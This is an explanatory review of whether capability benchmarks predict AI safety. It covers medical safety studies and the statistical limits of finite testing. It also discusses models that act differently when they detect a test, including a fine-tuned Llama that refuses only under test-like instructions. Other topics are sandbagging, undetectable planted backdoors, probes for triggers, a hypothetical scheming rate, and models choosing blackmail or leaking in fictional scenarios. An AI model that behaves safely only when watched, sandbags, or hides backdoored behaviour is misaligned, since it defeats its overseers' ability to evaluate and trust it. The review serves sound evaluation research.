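The strongest negative correlations are for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that ignorance counts as safe, which makes a strong negative correlation almost inevitable, as they acknowledge. The correlation still matters, because a model that does well on ordinary exams will probably know more that could help an attacker. WMDP does not test the model's propensity to share that knowledge.

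The compute correlations cover only 21 of the 26 chat models because Ren and colleagues could not get a training compute figure for every model. Where developers had not published one, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter and token counts, so an outsider could test GPT-4's capabilities but could not use this formula to check whether its safety scores were what its training compute would predict.

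These figures are fairly rough. A correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8 if the 26 models were independent, but they aren't, since some come from the same family, such as the two sizes of Llama 3. The wide range of model sizes also makes high correlations more likely. A test that can separate a tiny model from a large one may still be of little use for choosing between two leading models.

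### Two readings of a high correlation

A high correlation may mean that greater capability improves the safety property being measured. TruthfulQA, for example, asks about common misconceptions. A model that knows more should repeat fewer of them, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties this way, and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

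It may also mean that the benchmark measures capability under another name. The clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = E[(P(correct | c) − c)²] + E[P(correct | c)(1 − P(correct | c))],

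where c is the model's stated confidence and E is the average over questions. The first part is the calibration error. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the Brier score is zero for each. The second part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the less accurate model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the more accurate one, so the more accurate model gets a much better Brier score although it is no better calibrated. Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for Brier scores and 0.201 for a measure based only on the calibration error.

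The formula resolves the question for Brier scores, but most safety benchmarks have no such formula, and for those the correlation alone cannot show which interpretation is correct. Researchers could apply a safety technique that leaves a single model's capability unchanged and see whether its score changes. They could also check whether models with better scores cause less harm in use. The companies with the most capable models may also put the most work into safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other.

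If the first reading is right, a high published exam score is reassuring about the property that the safety benchmark measures, even to someone who has no other information about the model. It is not reassuring about properties whose correlation with exam scores is low or negative. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including backdoors, so their results have no bearing on whether capable models are less likely to have hidden dispositions.

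### Results on newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety tests, for convergent validity by comparing how they ranked 53 models. The correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were often weak, so "more capable models are less biased" could be true on one bias test and false on another. The tests are not necessarily bad, since their designers may have reasonably defined the label differently.

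They also found that BBQ accuracy followed the rankings on reasoning tests more closely than the rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for the questions that supply the missing fact. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate the abilities underlying 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. A single ability explained only 47% of the variance, and a good fit required three, which together explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. Safety therefore does not seem to be a single quantity that a capability score could predict.

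*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take unsafe actions when given tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the best ratings and one of the strongest tendencies towards unsafe actions. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated, but it was much safer than most models with higher ratings.

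*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, includes some of the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in safety training, but a developer can still train each model differently.

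By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely when operating a computer through long tasks. The pattern was especially clear among proprietary models. The comparison excludes runs that the agent failed to carry out, so these failures did not raise or lower weak models' results. *LPS-Bench* lists safety tuning as a likely cause alongside better instruction following and reasoning, so capability may not fully explain the pattern.

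Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much such results can depend on the scoring. They ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model has to judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets F1 = 2π/(1 + π). R-Judge has π = 0.527, so that model would score 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

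The choice of score also changed the apparent link with capability. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, compared with 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless.

AgentHarm, another of the four tests, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much they complete. Wang and colleagues subtract that from 1 to get a safety score, so a model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models they compared but got only 30% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Incompetence can't fully explain its safety score, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on GPQA and had one of the lower safety scores.

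Correlations found in small groups of models can also disappear when more models are tested. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records on R-Judge (ρ = −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. More capable models also seemed more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 when the researchers extended the group to 40. Many claims about capability and safety, in either direction, rest on groups no larger than these.

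### Medical exams and medical safety

Medicine allows a closer comparison, because a model can be tested both on a licensing exam and in situations where a bad answer could hurt someone. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exam question includes all the necessary facts and has one right answer. But a parent who asks how to treat a baby's fever may not mention that the baby is three weeks old.

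In late 2024, researchers put 222 questions of the kind patients ask to four public chatbots. Doctors who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated the answers, and the share they judged unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 13% for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can kill them. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information, and multiple-choice exams do not test whether a model asks. The chatbots are now out of date, and only one doctor rated each answer.

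#### Licensing exams and unethical requests

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared exam scores with safety directly in *JMedEthicBench*. They tested 22 models on 287 questions from Japan's 2025 medical licensing exam and on 2,345 conversations in which a user pressed for help with something that breached the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a model passed a conversation if all three of its replies scored above 2.

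The results for six models specialised in medicine, which Liu and colleagues also tested in English, were poor:

| Model | Exam, Japanese | Safety, Japanese | Exam, English | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 80.3% | 36.1% | 87.8% | 15.4% |
| II-Medical-32B | 66.6% | 16.9% | 76.0% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 56.8% | 34.8% | 57.1% | 16.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 53.5% | 13.5% | 76.9% | 9.5% |
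| II-Medical-8B | 39.0% | 14.7% | 32.8% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.6% | 26.1% | 35.9% | 16.4% |

HuatuoGPT-o1-72B answered four-fifths of the Japanese exam questions correctly but failed nearly two-thirds of the Japanese safety conversations. Across the six models, the Spearman correlation between exam and safety results was 0.49 in Japanese and 0.09 in English. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

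The results for the full group of 22 models are more favourable, and show that high exam scores and safe behaviour can go together. Most of the commercial models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, passed more than 85% of the safety conversations and scored more than 70% on the exam. In all five model series that Liu and colleagues compared by size, the larger models were safer.

Training on medical material, however, seems to have made models less safe. II-Medical-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with further medical training, had an average safety score of 4.50, against 5.60 for the original. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. These comparisons are more informative than the correlations because each compares a model with a further-trained version of itself.

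The way Liu and colleagues chose the questions may have given the commercial models some advantage. They kept a request only if at least two of five models refused it when it was asked directly, and those five included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which they later evaluated. The test also covers only whether models refuse unethical requests, so a model could pass it and still give an honest patient the wrong dose.

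#### Untidy patient histories

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) examined whether models can handle the way patients talk. Seven models were given clearly written cases, then versions with irrelevant details, emotional language, events out of order or contradictions. On the clear versions, five of the seven got 39 of 40 questions about clinical priority right, and the differences among the seven were not statistically significant.

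The models differed much more on the untidy versions. Shen and colleagues measured how efficiently each one extracted the relevant facts with an index equal to

recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1),

where recall is the share of the important facts the model found and purity is the share of its stated facts that were important. With irrelevant details added, the index ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold difference. The formula as written cannot exceed about 3.3, so the published values must include some further scaling, though this would not affect the ratio. Because the formula penalises long answers, some of the difference may come from wordiness.

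The measure of changed judgments is easier to interpret. In one set of cases, the patient contradicted the medical evidence, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests suggested alcohol-related liver damage. GPT-5 changed 27% of its initially correct judgments in these cases, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also changed 27%, and a version with extra medical training changed 50%. The medically trained version also changed its judgment more often when only the patient's age, sex or place of residence differed, in 13 of 40 pairs of cases compared with 6 for the original.

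A stable answer was not always a good sign. A compressed Qwen model rarely changed its judgment, but it also extracted very little of the relevant information from the untidy cases. Shen and colleagues compare this to advanced liver disease, in which blood enzyme levels can return to normal because few liver cells are left to release the enzymes.

The clear test was too easy, which explains part of the contrast between clear and untidy cases. Nearly every model got 39 out of 40, so the scores could not predict differences in anything else. A harder exam might have predicted some of the failures. The cases came from doctors at one institution, and a language model did the grading, although it agreed well with doctors on a sample.

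#### From English to Hausa

A model's exam score may also apply only to the language of the exam. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and nearby countries speak Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for partial, 0 for wrong or unusable and −1 for harmful.

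Five small models that can run on ordinary computers averaged 1.57 in English but −0.03 in Hausa. The one leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers in either language. When the results of all six models were pooled, scores were highest on sickle cell disease in English and lowest on it in Hausa, so strong performance in one language did not predict strong performance in the other.

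The strongest model did far better, which supports the idea that more capable models are safer. The results also show why a small model's good English score would be misleading in a Nigerian clinic. But the study had only 128 answers, and the raters often disagreed about what was harmful, especially when a model responded to an emergency with unintelligible text. Depending on how Gabriel and colleagues resolved those cases, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful.

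#### Improvement in stroke care

The best medical evidence that newer models are safer comes from *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026). A neurosurgeon played the patient in ten invented cases of stroke and related conditions. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and then had to order tests and treatment step by step. The researchers decided beforehand that, to count as safe for supporting stroke care, a model had to score at least 80% overall and make no critical mistakes, meaning errors that could directly threaten the patient's life.

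The average score rose from 48.7% for the nine models tested in October 2025 to 69.5% for the nine newer models tested in June 2026. Two models reached the threshold, Claude Fable 5 with 87.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 80.3%. Critical mistakes fell from 14 in the older group to three in the newer group.

Critical mistakes also lower the overall score, because the model gets no points for that half of the case. Each mistake can lower the score by at most 5 percentage points, so they account for no more than about six points of the 21-point gap between the two averages. The rest must come from better questioning, testing and treatment.

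The choice of models explains some of the improvement. The 2025 group had no Claude model, and both models that reached the threshold were Claude models. Comparing models from the same developer gives a smaller but consistent gain, averaging about 14 points:

| Developer's models | October 2025 | June 2026 | Critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 75.5% | 1, then 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 63.7% | 1, then 0 |
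| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.3% | 64.3% | 1, then 1 |
| Kimi K2 0711, Kimi K2.6 | 32.2% | 52.0% | 3, then 1 |

This is good evidence that models became more competent and less dangerous at the same task within a year. But an ordinary medical exam might not have predicted which ones were safe. Four of the 17 critical mistakes involved giving a clot-dissolving drug at the Western dose instead of the Japanese one, which an American examiner might have marked correct.

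Models with higher overall scores did not always make fewer critical mistakes. OpenAI's o3 scored 60.9% and made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher and made one. The neurosurgeon who played the patient also graded the models and knew which one he was testing. Each model went through each case only once, and Masuda and colleagues say repeated trials are necessary before concluding that a model reliably avoids these mistakes.

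## What a finite set of tests can prove

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed the ten stroke cases without a critical mistake. One can calculate how many trials a given level of assurance requires, but the answer depends on how the tests relate to real use.

### A clean run of n trials

Suppose that a model fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

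(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and medical researchers call it the rule of three. The approximation is too rough for ten trials, but the first equation gives p = 0.26. A model that made a critical mistake in a quarter of all stroke cases would therefore have about one chance in twenty of doing as well as the two Claude models did.

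After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 10,000 failures a day. This figure is not a forecast, since the true rate could be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability, and notes that the result depends on whether "failure" means only harmful text or also includes other unsuitable replies. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

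*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a drug trial reports no harm, reviewers ask how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of tests. If a grader misses half of a model's failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, or 20,000 failures a day in the example.

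A clean run, in which a model passes every test, is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) illustrates this with a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, a clean run should make them about 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise their confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

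The rule of three also assumes that the testers fixed n in advance and did not repeat the test until they got a run with no failures. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time, and its developer responds to each failure with a fix that has no effect, then starts a new run of 3,000 trials. Each run has a 5% chance of being clean, so after 14 runs the developer is more likely than not to have had a clean one.

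Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to check the results after every trial without this problem. Their method concerns new kinds of failure, on the assumption that the developer can fix or plan for the kinds it has already seen. It adapts a technique from 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. If R_t is the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure after t tests, the developer picks a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops at a time T for which

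P(R_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because, with probability 1 − α, the upper bound on R_t is valid at all times at once. On records of real coding sessions, this bound was tighter than those from the older technique. The guarantee requires tests drawn from actual use, or from a source whose relation to actual use is known. It also requires a reliable way to recognise failures, although the developer can use a cheaper, imperfect grader for some of the tests.

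### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers had the same problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

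Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without one is

R(t) = t₀/(t + t₀).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of testing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million must more or less believe, before testing, that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

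Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In data from one command and control system, the 40th failure came after 6,380 units of testing time and the 130th after 74,364. Between those two failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054 units. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults tend to show up first, and that the rarer ones left behind take longer to find and make less difference when removed. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

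They considered whether a developer's good record could make up the shortfall. If all n of a developer's previous products met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

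These results do not set a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. They thought that doubts about the testing equipment and its method of checking outputs had therefore become more important. Where the evidence still fell short, society could openly accept a less strict requirement or refuse to deploy the system.

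A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, so 30 million trials may be feasible. But people could hardly read 30 million replies, so another model would probably have to grade them. If that model always overlooked one kind of failure, the results would show no failures of that kind, however often they occurred.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but repeated trials of the same prompt may add little information. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt three times per model. There were no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Suppose testers run 1,000 prompts three times each and get 3,000 trials without a failure. In the extreme case where each prompt either always fails or never does, they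 have only 1,000 independent results, and the bound is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Leaving out part of real use can do more damage. If the tests omit a fraction w of it, the overall failure rate is

p_use = (1 − w) p_tested + w p_untested.

A run of n tests with no failures limits the failure rate on the tested kinds of request to 3/n, but it doesn't limit the rate on untested kinds, which could be as high as 1. With 3,000 clean trials and only 1% of real use left out, the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 110,000 failures a day at 10 million requests a day. A developer who knows how often each kind of request occurs can correct for having tested some kinds too rarely, but not for having left some out entirely.

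Some users also search for failures. If one prompt in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 3,000 random prompts will miss it 99.7% of the time. An attacker has no reason to choose prompts at random, and can share a successful one with thousands of other people. As Kaur puts it, a harm rate depends on who is searching and how, as well as on the model.

Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Their failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. If the attacks succeed against 90% of both groups, their failure provides no evidence either way. These success rates are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own on models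 already known to be safe or unsafe.

All these problems could arise even if a model treated a test like any other conversation. If it behaves differently when tested, p_tested may be wrong even for requests that perfectly match real use.

### Different models with identical test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available observations can single out one hypothesis. The argument uses the following definitions:

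- An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure. It covers a set H_E of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses, out of the set H of all possible histories.
- A hypothesis θ describes how the model would behave in every situation. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a after history h.
- The signal z is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. The model need not understand what the signal means.
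- P_θ is the probability distribution of test results if θ is true.

If θ\* is the true hypothesis, its indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that predicts the same test results:

I(E, θ\*) = {θ : P_θ = P_θ\*}.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only on H_E, that the possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on z, and that two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on all of H_E but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test using E can tell θ from θ′.

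The probability of a history is the product of its input probabilities, which the testing procedure determines, and the model's response probabilities, averaged over the signals present during testing. Since θ and θ′ give the same responses in all these cases, the products are equal and P_θ = P_θ′. Repeating the test would measure this shared distribution more precisely but would never distinguish the two hypotheses.

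The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The theorem shows that two such models would be indistinguishable, but not that a developer is likely to produce the worse one. The result would hold even without the signal, because a model could behave badly on inputs that nobody tried. But the signal makes the problem harder to fix, because a model that responds to signs of a test could answer testers and users differently even when they ask exactly the same questions.

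Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Every test layout had visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in deployment did. One agent consistently avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

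#### The Llama demonstration

To show that a language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The training data paired each request with two sets of instructions, one indicating a test and the other ordinary use. The model learned to answer with a label meaning "refuse" when the instructions indicated a test and one meaning "comply" when they indicated ordinary use. On new requests with the same two sets of instructions, it gave the intended label 100% of the time.

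When the instructions were paraphrased, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases:

| Meaning of the paraphrased instructions | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

In about four-fifths of the errors, the model produced neither label. When it did produce one, the label was almost always "refuse", whichever situation the instructions described. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wording and could barely distinguish testing from use.

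The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can create a policy that looks perfectly compliant in one fixed test. It does not show that such policies arise by accident. The model also produced only labels, so it never had to carry out or refuse a harmful request. A tester could have exposed this policy easily, either by trying the other set of instructions or by rewording the test instructions and noticing that the labels were missing.

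#### Hiding the signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the behaviour can be. Let R be the regime, testing or use, with equal probability, and let V be the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any action or set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information that everything the model observes gives about the regime. If the model's observations were exactly the same in both regimes, V would be zero.

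If the best possible guess about whether the model is being tested, based on the model's observations, is right 55% of the time, V can be at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. Making tests more realistic therefore reduces the possible difference, but this isn't enough for rare harms. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points this way, testers would have to ensure that even the best guess was right no more than 50.05% of the time.

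### The Evaluation Differential

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) names the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, and examines how it affects developers' claims. The paper responds to developers' reports that some recent models recognise tests, but its definition makes no assumption about why behaviour differs.

Take a behaviour that can be scored, such as how often a model deceives its user. Let P_T be its average score when a set of tasks appears in test-like contexts, and P_D the average when the same tasks appear in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

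ED = P_T − P_D.

The scoring rule must be the same in both contexts, because otherwise a change in the grading could look like a change in the model. A model has a separate ED for each behaviour.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two invented policies that an overall average cannot reveal the ED. Half the trials use test-like contexts and half use ordinary ones:

| | Test-like contexts | Ordinary contexts | Overall average | ED |
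|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both policies average 0.5, although the first behaves in opposite ways in the two contexts and the second behaves the same in both. An evaluator with only black-box access would see the difference by reporting the two columns separately. Many benchmarks have a more basic problem than the one in the proof, because they include only test-like contexts and so do not directly measure P_D.

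A numerical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that the ED is −0.20, then

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25.

The model would scheme in 25% of comparable situations in use, even though its test result was well within the limit. The 5% and the −0.20 are both hypothetical, and the −0.20 could not have been worked out from the test alone.

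Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend estimating the ED by repeating test tasks in realistic contexts, then removing possible clues one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. Their check that the two contexts differ includes asking people to tell them apart. But the realistic version is also a test, and the model may notice something artificial about it that people miss. The measured ED would then be too small. Some tasks, such as competition problems, may have no natural version.

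### Does inspecting the model solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that they apply to all reasoning from experience. Any finite set of observations is compatible with many theories, and scientists still learn from experiments. Santos-Grueiro accepts that this underdetermination is familiar from the philosophy of science, but thinks it is worse when the thing under study can respond to the experiment.

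The reply is right that testing is still useful despite the theorem. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a 90% chance that a model is safe everywhere, 9% that it is openly unsafe, and 1% that it is safe only in tests. If a long series of tests is certain to expose an openly unsafe model, a clean result rules out that possibility. The chance that the model is safe everywhere rises to 90/91, or 98.9%, and the chance that it is safe only in tests rises to 1.1%. More tests of the same kind can't reduce that 1.1%, because both remaining possibilities would produce the same results.

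To reduce the 1.1%, the evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under one of those hypotheses than the other. The developer's training records might provide it, as might tests that look less like tests. Knowing the model's architecture would add very little, since the same architecture can hold either set of weights.

Activations could also help. A probe, which is a classifier trained on activations, might detect 80% of models that are safe only in tests and raise a false alarm for 10% of the others. If it found nothing, the 1.1% would fall to about 0.25%. But those two rates would have to be estimated from other models, and the new model might be different. Butler and Finelli found a similar problem when they examined the structure of aircraft software. Engineers had hoped to get very high reliability by combining several separately written programs, but this depended on the programs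 failing independently, and confirming that would have taken as much testing as before.

Evidence from inspecting a model's internals, like test results, can fit more than one conclusion about the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, recommends adding white-box checks to behavioural tests but warns that a probe's failure to find something does not prove it is absent. In experiments with planted triggers, probes could still read the trigger from the activations after further training had suppressed the triggered behaviour, so finding that information did not show whether the model would act on it.

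Still, an evaluator who has the weights and the program that runs them has the information that a finite set of outputs leaves out, because together they determine how the model responds to every possible input. It is hard, though, to work out what that information implies for more inputs than anyone could try. Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, in some cases even with full access to the model.

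A mathematical proof about a model could in principle cover every input. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. For a language model, someone would also have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof.

### Claims that survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by what happens to them when behaviour differs between testing and use:

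| Claim | Effect of the difference | What the test still supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | None | The model did X under the tested conditions |
| The model does X no more often in use than in the test | None, if the test is known to be harsher than use | An upper bound on the rate in use |
| The model does X 5% of the time in use | Weaker | A range of possible rates, or a limit in one direction |
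| The model does X less than 10% of the time in use | Possibly reversed | A claim about test conditions only |

They call the first two claims "stable" and the third "degraded". They call the fourth "inverted" if the evidence suggests that the rate in use breaks the limit. If nobody can estimate the difference, they call the claim "undetermined" and recommend treating it as weakened.

A genuine success shows that the model can do X, even if the model recognised the test, but not how often it would do X for a user.

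A test that doesn't resemble ordinary use can still give an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, if the test is more likely to make the model fail. Suppose skilled attackers make 3,000 independent attempts to cause a failure and none succeeds. If ordinary requests are less likely to cause one, the upper bound of 0.1% also applies to ordinary users. It doesn't apply to attackers more skilled than the testers.

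It can be hard to know whether a test is harsher than real use. Engineers can load a beam with more weight than it will ever carry, and expect it to hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. A language model might refuse a crude request for a dangerous recipe but answer the same question when it comes up naturally in a long conversation about chemistry. An aggressive attack may also be easier to recognise as a test, and so make the model more careful than it would be with a real user. Developers can check by comparing the failure rate in their tests with the rate in a sample of real conversations, but a new model has no such conversations until people start using it.

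## Low scores as evidence that a model cannot do harm

An inability argument doesn't require predicting how a model will behave with real users. If a model can't find security flaws in software, nobody can use it to break into a power station that way, and it can't do so by itself. The argument also doesn't require knowledge of the model's architecture or weights. It is the only argument in which a low capability score directly supports a claim of safety.

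*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability from other grounds for calling a system safe, using the analogy of a diamond that a robber won't steal. The robber may be a baby who can't walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness). The head of a security firm may also vouch for the diamond's safety (deference), which for AI would mean accepting the word of a credible AI adviser. A developer that can show inability needs no safeguards against that particular harm, and would have little to fear if someone stole the model and removed its safety training.

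### The premises

Developers can set out such an argument in a safety case, a format that British nuclear regulation introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The version that Clymer and colleagues give can be condensed to five premises:

1. To cause the harm, the model or its user would have to carry out certain tasks.
2. A model that could carry out those tasks would also pass certain safer tests.
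3. The model fails the tests, even after a serious effort to draw out its best performance.
4. The model is not sandbagging, which means performing below its true capability on an evaluation.
5. New tools, further training and anything the model learns in use will not close the gap.

The argument assumes that any model that can cause the harm can do the necessary tasks, and that any model that can do those tasks can pass the tests. It follows that a model that can't pass the tests can't cause the harm. A model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, because it may lack something else that the harm requires. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one example of a test, opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. A model that can't open an account is very unlikely to support itself by working online, but opening an account is much easier than earning a living.

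Passing a capability test is still evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can cause some harm, that every model able to cause it would pass the test, and that 30% of the others would pass too. A failure then lowers the 10% to zero, while a pass raises it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.27), or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but in general a failure rules out the harm, while a pass only makes it more likely. This holds only if the test is no harder than the real task, because a dangerous model could otherwise fail it.

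Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the argument to cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. For conventional attacks, they define each scenario by a type of attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They recommend checking the easiest attacks first, because a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

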